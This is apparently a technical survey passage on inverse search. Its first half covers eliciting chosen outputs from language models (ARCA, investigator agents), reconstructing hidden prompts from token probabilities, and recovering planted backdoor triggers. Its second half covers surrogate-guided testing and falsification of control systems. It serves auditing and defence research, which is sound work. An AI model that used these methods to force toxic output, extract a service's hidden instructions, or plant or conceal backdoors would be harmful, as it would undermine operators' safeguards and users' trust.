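2. Try several random tokens there, compute the gradient for each and average the results.
3. Rank the whole vocabulary by the estimate based on this average.
4. Run the model on the highest-ranked tokens and keep the best.
5. Move to another position, and stop when the model produces the wanted completion or the search reaches its limit.

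An earlier method, AutoPrompt, uses only the gradient at the current token. Another, GBDA, searches over token probabilities at each position and takes the most probable tokens at the end. The table gives average success rates on GPT-2, a model with 762 million parameters.

| Wanted completion | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a US senator | 72% | 58% | 5% at most |
| Name of a US senator, prompt in lower case | 55% | 30% | 5% at most |
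| Three-token toxic comment that at least one run could produce | 58% | 29% | 4% |

The last row leaves out every comment for which all runs of all methods failed. With those included, each method failed more often than it succeeded. Some of the omitted comments may have no prompt that produces them, but the experiment cannot distinguish them from comments whose prompts the searches missed. Certifying that a model lacks a failure is an unsolved problem, according to Jones and colleagues.

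ARCA can also search for the prompt and the completion together when the auditor specifies only a property, such as a French prompt with an English completion. This requires a score for the property, and the search exploits any errors in it. When a neural toxicity classifier supplied the score, the search returned text that the classifier misjudged and the auditors did not want. Jones and colleagues replaced the classifier with a cruder score that adds up one value per token.

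Most of the prompts were gibberish. Adding a term for fluency made them more natural, and some then exposed factual errors, such as a senator assigned to the wrong state. Of 100 prompts that produced toxic comments in GPT-2, 20 also did so in GPT-3, a larger model.

### Training a model to propose prompts

ARCA starts a new search for every output. Another approach, similar to the learned inverses in the previous section, is to train a second model that takes an output and proposes prompts for it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call this model an *investigator* in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. Both the investigator and its target were versions of Llama-3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters.

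The training has three stages. In the first, the target continues a million pieces of web text, and the investigator learns to predict each original text from its continuation. The resulting prompts are usually on the right topic but often don't produce the exact output. In the second stage, the investigator proposes several prompts for each output, and training favours those that make the output more probable.

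The second stage tends to settle on one trick, which is to ask the target to repeat the wanted text. This works but tells an auditor little. The third stage therefore trains further investigators with the reward

log p(output | prompt) − λ · log q(prompt | output),

where p is the target's probability and q is the probability that the earlier investigators would have proposed that prompt. Prompts that ask for repetition now score badly. Later rounds found other approaches, such as opening with a list of topics or writing a passage that the wanted text naturally continues.

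Li and colleagues tested the method on 4,096 outputs that the target had produced from known 64-token texts. The table gives the average log-probability of the wanted output (closer to zero is better) and the entropy of the proposed prompts (higher means more varied).

| Investigator | Average prompt | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
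| After the second stage | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| All rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

The combined investigators do worse on average than the second stage alone, but their best prompts are better because they try more approaches. The known texts served only for comparison. A completely different prompt counted as a success if it made the output at least as probable as the known text did, so this test does not measure whether the investigators recovered the original text.

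The investigators can also work from a description of the output. In one test, they searched for prompts that would make the target endorse each of 3,600 wrong answers to common questions, such as that red makes bulls angry. At least one of 25 prompts succeeded for 85% of the wrong answers, and using 75 prompts from three rounds raised this to 93%. The first stage alone reached 82%, so the later stages added little here.

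These figures depend on what counts as a success. In one example, the prompt is a first-person account of a vampire bite, and the target's reply describes the transformation to come. The reply could express a false belief or just continue the story. The judge was the same Llama model as the target, which makes the percentages less reliable.

Newer investigators can choose between several tools. The agent in *AuditBench* (2026) is a general language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that can sample the target in unusual formats or read its internal activations. Its task is also broader, because it must find a model's hidden behaviour without being given an output to aim for.

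### Reconstructing a prompt from probabilities

Recovering the prompt that someone used requires more information than a short reply contains. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these tens of thousands of numbers depend on the whole prompt. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the next-token probabilities. For Llama-2 7B, it recovered 27% of prompts exactly. The average BLEU score of its reconstructions, which measures the overlap of short word sequences between two texts on a scale from 0 to 100, was 59.

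Many services do not reveal all these probabilities. Morris and colleagues also examined cases where the user sees only the most probable tokens, can ask for one token's probability at a time, or receives only sampled text. With enough queries, a user can work out the hidden probabilities.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) uses the probabilities from several consecutive steps to recover the prompt. These would be too much data to process directly, but a model computes all its probabilities from a much shorter hidden vector, so a linear map can compress them without losing information. In Llama-2 7B, 4,096 numbers determine the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens. The method raised the share of prompts recovered exactly by a factor of 2 to 3.5, in one case from 17% to 60%.

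The task is harder with text alone. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes recovering a user's prompt, where the observer may see only one reply, from recovering a service's hidden instructions, where the observer can send many queries and compare the replies. The paper assumes that the observer also has the model's weights.

### What the injectivity theorem assumes

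Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with probability one, different prompts give different hidden states in a transformer that generates text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, which include tanh and GELU but not ReLU. It also requires that training start from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution and take finitely many gradient steps, with step sizes below 1.

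The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' hidden states at the last token as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are smooth, this function is *analytic*, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, just as a nonzero polynomial in one variable has only finitely many roots. Nikolaou and colleagues exhibit one choice of weights for which the states differ, so random weights make them equal with probability zero. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero. Outside a measure-zero set of starting weights, a gradient step cannot map a set of positive volume into a set of measure zero, so training does not create collisions either.

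Someone can still build a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also does not cover models with weights rounded to save memory, although no collisions appeared in tests on several models rounded to 4 or 8 bits.

The SIPIT algorithm recovers the prompt from left to right, because the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Once the earlier tokens are known, SIPIT tries next tokens until the computed state matches the observed one. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials, instead of about 10⁹⁴ for a search over whole prompts. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error in an average of 28 seconds each, compared with over an hour per prompt when tokens were tried in random order.

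This speed depends on having the hidden state at every position. The last state alone also identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

The theorem does not help find a prompt that produces a chosen text. Suppose a model has only three prompts, with hidden states −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, and replies "yes" if the state is positive and "no" otherwise. The map from prompts to states is injective, but two prompts produce "yes". Someone who wants a "yes" also has no hidden state to start from. They could choose a positive one, such as 0.5, but no prompt leads to it. Injectivity means that each state has at most one prompt, so a state may have none. A real model has finitely many prompts but infinitely many possible vectors, so almost every vector has no prompt.

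### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Researchers can test both questions with planted backdoors, because whoever planted a trigger knows the right answer. For the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the organisers fine-tuned Pythia models so that each of 100 target strings had ten secret triggers that produced it. Participants received the model's weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the 800 triggers for the rest (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*).

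The challenge had two scores, both based on BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. *Recall* compares each planted trigger with the most similar one that a participant submitted. The second, REASR, compares the model's output on the submitted triggers with the target string. Maloyan and colleagues give these results for the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Method | Recall: similarity to planted triggers | REASR: similarity of output to target |
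|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences | 0.14–0.17 | Not reported |

GCG resembles ARCA but considers all positions at once. It builds a shortlist of replacements for each position, tests a random selection of them and makes the one that helps most. The published version has a REASR score of 0.068 and the winning team's version 0.987, although both use the same basic method. A search may therefore fail because of its settings rather than the model.

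The winners' recall of 0.167 is about what random sentences score, since these share some words with the planted triggers by chance. It therefore does not mean that the winners found 17% of the triggers. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), a winning team reports that it elicited 100% of the target outputs in its own tests, but that no participant correctly identified the planted triggers. Another participant's account, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), makes the slightly weaker claim that the recovered triggers mostly did not match the planted ones.

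More computing time would probably not have closed this gap, because the searches were maximising the probability of the target, and the planted triggers usually do not maximise it. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the planted triggers themselves, it stayed there for only about 33% of them in the final models and 5.5% in the practice-round models. In all other cases it moved to a nearby string that made the target more probable.

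Unlike a real investigator, the participants knew the exact target outputs and some of the triggers, and they had the weights from before the fine-tuning. An attacker might also use one of the cryptographic backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

### Recovering planted triggers since the challenge

A backdoor often responds to inputs other than the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words set off the same behaviour, and *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) treats finding any working trigger as a separate problem from finding the planted one. A working trigger shows that the model can misbehave, but it is weak evidence of tampering, because searches such as ARCA also force unwanted outputs from models that nobody has tampered with.

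*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) criticises several earlier trigger searches for never showing that they had found the true triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested this and found that three gradient-based methods never recovered the planted trigger, producing instead generic strings that get past the model's safety training. Ranking candidate strings by how often each set off the behaviour did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but this requires the trigger to be among the candidates. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, add a final stage that tests each candidate with reworded prompts and small changes to separate real triggers from other strings with similar effects.

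Short triggers are easier to find. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested a method called CSO on four models and two data sets. CSO recovered a three-token trigger in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, while the baseline method recovered it in 7 to 19. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10¹⁴ combinations, whereas the triggers in the 2023 challenge could be whole sentences.

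Some newer methods search without starting from a target output. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. Their scanner gets a model to reproduce this text, then ranks pieces of it by whether they cause the unusual attention patterns and output probabilities typical of triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and none of 13 clean ones. These figures don't show how often it recovered the exact trigger.

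Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examines the weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. This identifies one token, not the whole phrase. The result comes from a single author and has not been independently confirmed.

All these methods look for a particular string, but a backdoor may respond to a topic or a situation instead. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released scanner on both kinds of backdoor. On a public model with an ordinary string trigger, the scanner ranked the true trigger first. It flagged none of 18 models whose hidden behaviour depended on the type of task, although fragments of the planted content appeared in the text it extracted from all 18. Memorised text may not help much in finding such backdoors either. For a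 model with a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found that only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with it.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers that are conditions, such as the prompt implying that the year is 2028. They assumed the investigator already knows the hidden behaviour. Their methods look for a change to the model's internal activations that produces this behaviour, then interpret the change by comparing it with known features of the model. The methods identified the condition in models with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

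## Testing with a learned stand-in: choosing the output first

Someone who tests braking software or a purchased controller often has only the executable program and a log of its earlier runs. The tester can then train a surrogate on the log, search the surrogate for an input that should produce the wanted output, and run that input on the real program.

### Why evenly spread inputs leave outputs untested

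Most black-box test methods choose among inputs. *Equivalence partitioning* divides inputs into classes that the system should handle alike and tests a few from each. *Adaptive random testing* draws random inputs and favors those far from the ones already tried. Neither method controls which outputs the tests produce.

Under a constant braking force, for example, a vehicle's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. If a tester spreads the speeds evenly from zero to the maximum, half of the tests fall in the shortest quarter of the range of distances and only about 6% in the longest eighth.

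*Artificial intelligence enabled output space exploration for guided test case generation*, a patent granted to Siemens in 2023, gives an example with about 2,000 existing tests of a vehicle's brakes. The goal is 250 tests for each band of braking distances.

| Braking distance in feet | Existing tests | Tests missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 888 | 0 |
| 101–200 | 392 | 0 |
| 201–300 | 228 | 22 |
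| 301–400 | 189 | 61 |
| 401–500 | 136 | 114 |
| 501–600 | 100 | 150 |
| 601–700 | 54 | 196 |
| Over 700 | 16 | 234 |

Eight bands of 250 tests each require 2,000 tests, so the existing number would be enough if they were spread evenly over the outputs. Because they are spread unevenly, the bands are 777 tests short. Adding more tests of the same kind would fill the gaps slowly, because only 0.8% of them fall in the last band. Getting 250 there would take about 31,000 tests.

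Whether filling the gaps finds more faults depends on where the faults are. Suppose a fault affects 1% of the inputs that lead to distances over 700 feet, and no others. Sixteen random tests in that band have a 15% chance of revealing it, and 250 have a 92% chance. If faults are equally common at all distances, moving tests from one band to another gains nothing. The Siemens patent mentions empirical comparisons in which random testing was as effective as testing by classes of input. Dividing the outputs into bands is a similar idea, so separate evidence is needed that it finds more faults than random testing.

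### The Siemens method

Christof Budnik, Marco Gario, Georgi Markov and Zhu Wang presented a way to fill such gaps in *Guided test case generation through AI enabled output space exploration* (2018). The patent application by Budnik, Markov and colleagues (2021) describes these steps:

1. Train a neural network on recorded runs that someone has verified as correct, such as old test cases or operating logs.
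2. Choose an output that the recorded runs do not cover.
3. Search the network backwards for an input that produces this output.
4. Run the input on the real system and compare its output with the network's.
5. If the two agree, add the input to the test suite. If they differ by more than a set threshold, ask an expert to find out why.

Step 3 is gradient inversion, applied to the surrogate instead of the real system.

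A neural surrogate can be easier to search than the program it imitates. Suppose a program prints "overload" for weights above 900 and "ok" otherwise. Below 900, the output never changes, so a search gets stuck on this plateau. *A Generative Neural Network Framework for Automated Software Testing* (2020) argues that neural networks are well suited to such plateaus because the networks are continuous and differentiable. A network trained on weights from both sides of 900 turns the step into a slope that a search can climb. But if every recorded weight was below 900, the network learns a plateau too. The paper also cites results that large enough networks avoid local optima, but these concern the search for network parameters during training, and a search for inputs can still get stuck.

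The evidence for the Siemens method is thin. The short 2018 paper demonstrates it on an industrial train control system and claims only that it "potentially improves" the detection of defects. The patent gives no figures for faults found. A convincing test would be to plant known faults in several systems and compare how many the method finds with how many random testing finds in the same number of runs.

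### Choosing the next output

The simplest rules are to pick an uncovered output at random or to pick the one farthest from any covered output. The Siemens patent adds two methods that are more elaborate.

*Rule-based output generation* compares a histogram of the outputs so far with a target histogram, which an expert draws up from the requirements and knowledge of where errors are likely. It then shifts a recorded output by a large amount into a gap. For instance, a tester could start from a run that ended at 650 feet and ask for an input that leads to 750 feet.

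*Enhanced adaptive random output generation* also shifts a recorded output, but requires the new input to stay close to the recorded one. It assumes that inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together and that the output jumps at the edge of such a region, so it searches for a small input change that causes a disproportionately large output change.

A surrogate is poorly suited to finding such jumps. If no recorded run lies inside the failure region, the training data contains no sign of it. When a small change to the input sharply changes the surrogate's output, the cause may well be a flaw in the surrogate, like the flaws that lead digit classifiers to label noise as a digit with high confidence. Going from 650 to 750 feet is easier because the network only has to continue a trend.

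An uncovered output may also be impossible. If the brakes always stop the vehicle within 780 feet, no input leads to 900 feet, but the surrogate may still return an input for it. When the real system then gives a different output, the tester cannot tell whether 900 feet is impossible or the surrogate proposed the wrong input.

### When the system and the surrogate disagree

Suppose the surrogate predicts 750 feet for some input and the real system reports 620. The surrogate may be wrong because it never saw a similar case. The tester then adds the input and the correct output, 620, to the training data and trains the network again. Alternatively, the software may contain an error, and 620 is too short. The comparison cannot distinguish these cases, so the expert has to know the right answer from the specification or from physics. (The patent's claims say to retrain with the real system's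 output. One passage of its description says to use the surrogate's own output instead, which would teach the network nothing new.)

Budnik and colleagues expect the method to save experts time, because they need to inspect only the mismatches. The saving depends on how many mismatches there are. The method targets outputs that are rare or absent in the training data, so many of the mismatches are likely to be the surrogate's errors.

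They also take agreement to mean that the system works correctly for the new output, which is too strong a conclusion. The surrogate learned from the system's own runs, so it can copy a mistake that those runs did not expose. Suppose the braking software ignores wet rails, and every recorded run was on dry ones. The surrogate will have learned that rain makes no difference, so it will give the same wrong distance for a wet track as the software does.

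### How far inside the target to aim

Suppose the surrogate's output differs from the system's by at most e for every allowed input. To guarantee that the system's output is at least t, the surrogate's output must be at least t + e. To guarantee that the system's output falls within a band, the surrogate's output must be at least e from both ends of the band and inside it. For example, if e is 30 feet and the band is 600 to 700 feet, the predicted distance must be between 630 and 670 feet. If the band is narrower than 2e, no prediction can guarantee that the system's output falls within it.

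The bound e also helps to prove that a target t is unreachable. If the surrogate's output is below t − e for every input, which one can prove with interval methods, the system never reaches t.

The two-unit network shows how much such a bound is worth. Suppose a tester treats it as a black box and runs it only at the corners of the square. The outputs are 0 at (0, 0) and (0, 1), −1 at (1, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). The surrogate

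s(x1, x2) = x1·(2·x2 − 1)

reproduces all four. Comparing s with the network's formula shows that the error never exceeds 0.125. For the target f ≥ 0.5, this gives the following sets of inputs:

| Condition | Share of the square | Relation to the target |
|---|---|---|
| s ≥ 0.625 | 4.1% | Every input reaches it |
| s ≥ 0.5 | 7.7% | The surrogate's own prediction |
| f ≥ 0.5 | 9.4% | The true preimage |
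| s ≥ 0.375 | 12.9% | Contains every input that reaches it |

With a known error bound, four runs are therefore enough for both an under-approximation and an over-approximation of the preimage.

The hard part is knowing e, because the tester in this example sees an error of zero on all four runs and cannot compare s with a formula.

Known Lipschitz constants can bound the surrogate's error. If the system's constant is L, the surrogate's is M, and the surrogate is exact at a recorded input, then its error within a distance r of that input is at most (L + M)·r. Here L is 2 and M is 3. The centre of the square differs from each corner by 0.5 in both inputs, so the bound there is 2.5, which is 20 times the largest error anywhere. A bound this loose is useless, and making it small takes many more runs.

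### False alarms, misses and missing data

In practice, testers rarely know e, so they run every candidate on the real system. This removes *false alarms*, inputs that the surrogate wrongly predicts will reach the target, but not *misses*, inputs that do reach the target on the real system although the surrogate predicts they won't.

The point (0.75, 0.75) can be a false alarm or a missed witness, depending on the target. The surrogate's output there is 0.375 and the network's is 0.5. If the target is an output between 0.3 and 0.4, the point is a candidate, and running the network on it once shows that it is a false alarm. If the target is f ≥ 0.5, the point is a witness, but the surrogate's output is too low, so the tester never runs the network on it. The surrogate misses 18% of this preimage, and checking its candidates can't reveal this because the missed inputs are not among them. The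 tester might find some of them by also running the network on random inputs, or on inputs where the surrogate's output falls just short of the target.

The surrogate is least reliable where there are no data, and the Siemens method searches for exactly those places. Training minimises the average error over the recorded runs, so large errors on a few runs have little effect. In the braking example, an error of 200 feet on all 16 runs above 700 feet adds only 1.6 feet to the average absolute error. Where there are no runs, the training data do not constrain the network, so two networks that fit the recorded runs equally well can make very different predictions. Retraining helps over time because each new run adds data where the method is searching.

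Sometimes an engineer wants ranges of inputs instead of single candidates. A steel mill, for example, may want the ranges of settings that keep a tube's wall thickness even to within a given limit. Oses, Legarretaetxebarria and colleagues (2019), in *Determining input variable ranges in Industry 4.0*, compute a model's output on a grid of inputs, label each grid point "inside" or "outside" the target range, and train a decision tree on the labels. The tree returns boxes of inputs, much as RF-ProVe does.

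In their example, the function is x1 + x2, both inputs range from −1 to 1, and the target is an output between 0 and 1. With a grid spacing of 0.2, the tree classified every grid point correctly. Of 10,000 random test inputs, 4,501 fell in the tree's boxes, but 708 of these gave outputs outside the target. The boxes contained every test input that gave an output in the target. They extend about halfway from the last grid point inside the target to the first one outside, so they include too many inputs along the slanted border. A finer grid reduces this error but is practical only with few input variables.

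Oses and colleagues note that if the function is a trained model, its error adds to the grid's. They therefore recommend testing the ranges on data with observed outputs. Otherwise, the test can only show how well the boxes describe the model.

### Choosing tests where models disagree

A tester can also choose tests where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain. Several models fitted to the same recorded runs usually make similar predictions near those runs and different ones elsewhere, so the differences roughly show where a surrogate is unreliable.

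In *Uncertainty-Driven Black-Box Test Data Generation*, Walkinshaw and Fraser (2016) create such models by genetic programming, which starts from random formulas and repeatedly recombines and alters those that fit best. In each round, their method generates 1,000 random inputs, runs all the models on them and picks the five on which the models' outputs are most spread out. It then runs the real program on these five and adds the results to the training data.

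One example is a program that computes the body mass index, a person's weight divided by the square of their height. Given three random inputs, the method chose a height of −62.41 metres. One of the models contained e to the power of minus the height, which is enormous at that height. The test may show that the program accepts negative heights, but it provides little information about how the program handles real people's measurements. Models can disagree widely on an input that makes no sense, so the limits on the inputs matter here as well.

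Walkinshaw and Fraser tested eight functions from two Java libraries for mathematics and dates, and planted small errors (mutants) in the code. After 60 rounds, their method had killed more mutants on average than random or adaptive random testing for all eight functions. They considered the difference statistically significant for four.

Some of these differences are small. For a Bessel function, the method killed 447.5 mutants on average, compared with 442.8 for random testing. The largest gain was for a function that converts periods to weeks, where the method averaged 305, random testing 250 and adaptive random testing 272. But the method's median for that function was the same as adaptive random testing's, and one very successful run accounts for much of the higher average. Learning the models also takes time, so the method is most useful when each test is slow or a person has to check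 the result. All eight functions return one value and need no sequence of earlier calls, which makes them easier to model than most software.

This experiment provides better evidence than the Siemens demonstration, but for a different claim, that disagreement between models helps find inputs about which they have learned little. Searching for disagreement does not target a chosen output.

### Learning how to correct a starting state

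For a control system, the input is often a starting state, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and the output is its state some time later. Because the system runs in a loop, deciding whether it can ever reach a target is harder than for a single network. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove that this question is undecidable even when the controlled process is trivial and the controller is a ReLU network of fixed depth with three inputs and three outputs. Searching for a starting state that leads to the target at one given time limits the number of steps, but the search may still fail to find such a state.

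In *NeuralExplorer*, Goyal and Duggirala train a network to predict the correction to the starting state that moves the state at time t by a given amount. They call this function *inverse sensitivity*. The training data come from ordinary forward runs. If two runs start 0.1 apart and end 0.3 apart, the pair shows that moving the end state by 0.3 requires moving the starting state by 0.1.

The search starts from a random state. It runs the system, measures the gap between the final state and the target, uses the network to compute a correction to the starting state, and runs the system again from the corrected state. This resembles a Newton step with a learned formula in place of the Jacobian. Every round runs the real system or its simulator, which reveals errors in the surrogate.

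Goyal and Duggirala tested this on 14 systems with up to six state variables. They report that after five rounds, the remaining gap was below 10% of the original in almost all cases. In their detailed results, however, 13 of the 14 systems had an average gap above 10% for at least one of the ten targets tried on each system, with a maximum of 31%.

*NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) explains why the search often stops short of the target. The correction the network has to predict shrinks near the target, but the network's error does not shrink with it and can become larger than the correction. NExG trains the network only on pairs of runs that start very close together, moves towards the target in small steps, and reruns the simulator every few steps.

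They prove a bound on the remaining distance after k rounds, which one can write as

dₖ ≤ (1 − q·γ)ᵏ·d₀ + b, with γ = 1 − ε·R.

Here d₀ is the original distance and q is the share of the gap that the search tries to close in each round. The network's relative error, ε, slows the search. R measures how unevenly the system stretches the distances between runs (the largest stretch factor divided by the smallest). The floor b limits how close the search can get, and it grows with the part of the error that does not shrink with the correction. For example, with q = 0.5, ε = 0.05 and R = 4, γ is 0.8 and each round removes 40% of the gap. After ten rounds, the remaining distance is 0.6% of d₀, plus b.

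The theorem requires ε to be less than 1/R. The networks' average relative errors were between 4% and 17%, and at 10% the guarantee holds only if R is below 10. In a chaotic system R soon becomes very large, and Goyal and colleagues warn that the search can then fail badly. In the experiments, the network predicted only the direction of each correction, and the search made the correction as long as the desired change at the end. The guarantee therefore also depends on how close the true length of the correction is to the length of that change.

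On 20 systems with neural controllers, NExG reduced the gap to an average of 0.3–3.9% of its original size, compared with 4.3–22.5% for NeuralExplorer, and it usually needed far fewer simulations. In another test, Goyal and colleagues drew a box around the states that one system seemed able to reach and picked 200 random points in it, of which NExG reached 137. Most of the failed searches ended at the edge of the allowed starting states, which suggests that those targets would need starting states outside the allowed set, although the searches might instead have taken a wrong path.

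They also compared NExG with S-TaLiRo, a tool that looks for violations by minimising a robustness score, which is negative when a run breaks the requirement. NExG achieved a negative average score on 17 of the 20 systems and S-TaLiRo on nine. NExG needed 3 to 34 simulations on average, while S-TaLiRo needed 8 to 150.

These counts exclude the 440 simulations per system used for training (40 starting states with ten neighbours each). S-TaLiRo had a limit of 100 or 150 simulations in total. NExG therefore used more simulations than S-TaLiRo for a single requirement, and it saves simulations only when a designer wants to explore many targets on the same system. The tools can also work together. In one case, S-TaLiRo found no violation in 100 simulations, and NExG started from S-TaLiRo's best attempt and found one on its fourth simulation.

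### Solving for counterexamples on a surrogate

When the real system is a machine-learning model that the tester can query at will, the tester can generate as much training data for the surrogate as needed. *MLCHECK* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) uses this to find inputs on which a model breaks a stated property. Its surrogate is a decision tree or a small neural network, simple enough for a solver to analyse exactly.

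One such property is individual fairness, which requires that changing only a sensitive feature, such as a person's sex, never changes the prediction. A violation is a pair of inputs, so the search is over two inputs at once. MLCheck works as follows:

1. Run the model on random inputs and train the surrogate on its predictions.
2. Translate the surrogate and the opposite of the property into one logical formula.
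3. Ask the solver Z3 for values that satisfy the formula. These are a counterexample on the surrogate.
4. Run the counterexample on the real model, and keep it as a test if it breaks the property there too.
5. If the model's prediction differs from the surrogate's, add the input and the model's prediction to the training data. After several such cases, retrain the surrogate and repeat.

If the surrogate is a decision tree, for example, the solver looks for two leaves with different predictions that two people differing only in sex could reach. Unlike gradient search, the solver cannot get stuck in a flat region, and it can prove that the surrogate has no counterexample. That proof covers only the surrogate, so the search can still miss counterexamples in the system being tested.

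Sharma and colleagues tested 56 models trained on 24 data sets. They report that MLCheck could find more violations than specialised tools in a similar time, and that it did best on hard tasks where the other tools found nothing. Besides fairness, they checked whether classifiers respect relations between concepts, such as every dog being an animal.

They also checked for backdoors with a known trigger. They counted a model as vulnerable only if every input containing the trigger gets the attacker's chosen label, so a single input on which the trigger fails is a counterexample and makes the model count as safe. This definition is too strict for security purposes, because a trigger that works on 99% of inputs is still dangerous.

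## Testing guided by a score: finding violations in controllers and vehicles

MLCheck searches for inputs on which a property fails, but it has no measure of how close other inputs come to failing. For a vehicle or an aircraft, a tester can often measure how close a run came to breaking a requirement, and a search can use that number to choose the next run. Most falsification tools work this way. They run the controller with a simulated vehicle or machine and treat the whole as a black box.

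### Turning a requirement into a number

Suppose a car's speed must stay below 120 for 20 seconds. The *robustness score* of a run is 120 minus the peak speed during that time. A run with a peak speed of 112 scores 8, and one with a peak of 123 scores −3. A negative score means a violation, so the search looks for inputs that make the score as low as possible.

*Signal temporal logic* is a language for requirements about quantities that change over time. It builds the score of a compound requirement from the scores of its parts:

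| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| A quantity is below a limit at one moment | The limit minus the quantity |
| Not A | The score of A with its sign changed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | The larger of the two scores |
| A throughout a time window | The smallest score of A in the window |
| A at some time in a window | The largest score of A in the window |

"If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its score is the larger of the scores for "not A" and B. For example, one benchmark requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, then the speed stays below 35 for the first four. If the engine peaks at 2,900 rpm and the speed reaches 38 in those four seconds, A scores 100 and B scores −3. "Not A" therefore scores −100, and the whole requirement scores −3, so the run violates it. If the engine peaks at 3,200 rpm and the speed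 reaches 40, the requirement scores 200. It holds even though the car went faster, because the engine did not stay below 3,000 rpm.

### Reducing an input signal to a few numbers

The input to such a system is usually a signal, such as the position of a pedal over time. Most of the experiments below use the same model of a car's automatic transmission. Its inputs are the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. Its outputs are vehicle speed, engine speed and gear. If each input took a new value every 0.01 seconds, a 30-second run would have 6,000 input numbers.

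Testers therefore describe each signal by a few *control points*, which fix its value at certain times, and fill in the rest by a simple rule. If each pedal holds its position for five seconds at a time, 12 numbers describe the whole run. The search then cannot find violations that require a pedal to move more often.

*An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi, 2017) describes a search that chooses the times of a signal's control points as well as their values. Suppose a violation requires a signal to stay below 0.2 until time 0.51 and above 0.8 from time 0.55 to time 1. A signal made of equally long constant pieces needs at least 11 pieces, because no smaller number puts a boundary between 0.51 and 0.55. If the search can move the boundary, two pieces are enough. The method starts with constant signals and adds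 control points one at a time.

### Bayesian optimisation

A simulation can take seconds or hours, so choosing each run well is worth some computation. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next run. The model is usually a *Gaussian process*, which predicts a bell curve of possible scores for every input. The centre of the curve is the expected score, and its width shows how uncertain the prediction is. The curve is typically narrow near tested inputs and wide far from them.

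The method of Silvetti and colleagues works as follows:

1. Run the system on a few random inputs and record the scores.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the inputs and scores.
3. Generate new inputs spread over the whole input space, and compute for each the probability that its score is negative.
4. Pick one of these inputs at random, with chances proportional to those probabilities, and run the system on it.
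5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, until the search has found enough violations or reaches its limit.

Suppose the model predicts a score of 8 with a standard deviation of 4 for one input, and a score of 20 with a standard deviation of 15 for another. The probability of a negative score is 2.3% for the first input and 9.1% for the second. The search is therefore about four times as likely to pick the second input, whose predicted score is less certain.

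Silvetti and colleagues tested the method on the transmission, running 50 searches per requirement. They compared it with an earlier Gaussian-process method, GP-UCB, and with three search methods in the tool S-TaLiRo, one of which was uniform random sampling. The table shows the average number of simulations needed to find a violation. For S-TaLiRo, it includes only the best result of the three methods.

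| Requirement | New method | GP-UCB | S-TaLiRo's best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 160 and engine at most 4,500 rpm for 30 s | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 (random) |
| If the engine stays at or below 4,500 rpm, speed at most 75 for 10 s | 3.2 | 7.9 | 12.8 (cross-entropy) |
| The same with 4,000 rpm | 8.5 | 13.6 | 43.1 (Monte Carlo) |
| If speed exceeds 80 within 10 s, engine at most 4,500 rpm for 30 s | 5.0 | 5.4 | 10.0 (cross-entropy) |
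| The same with a speed of 90 | 7.7 | 10.5 | 11.0 (random) |

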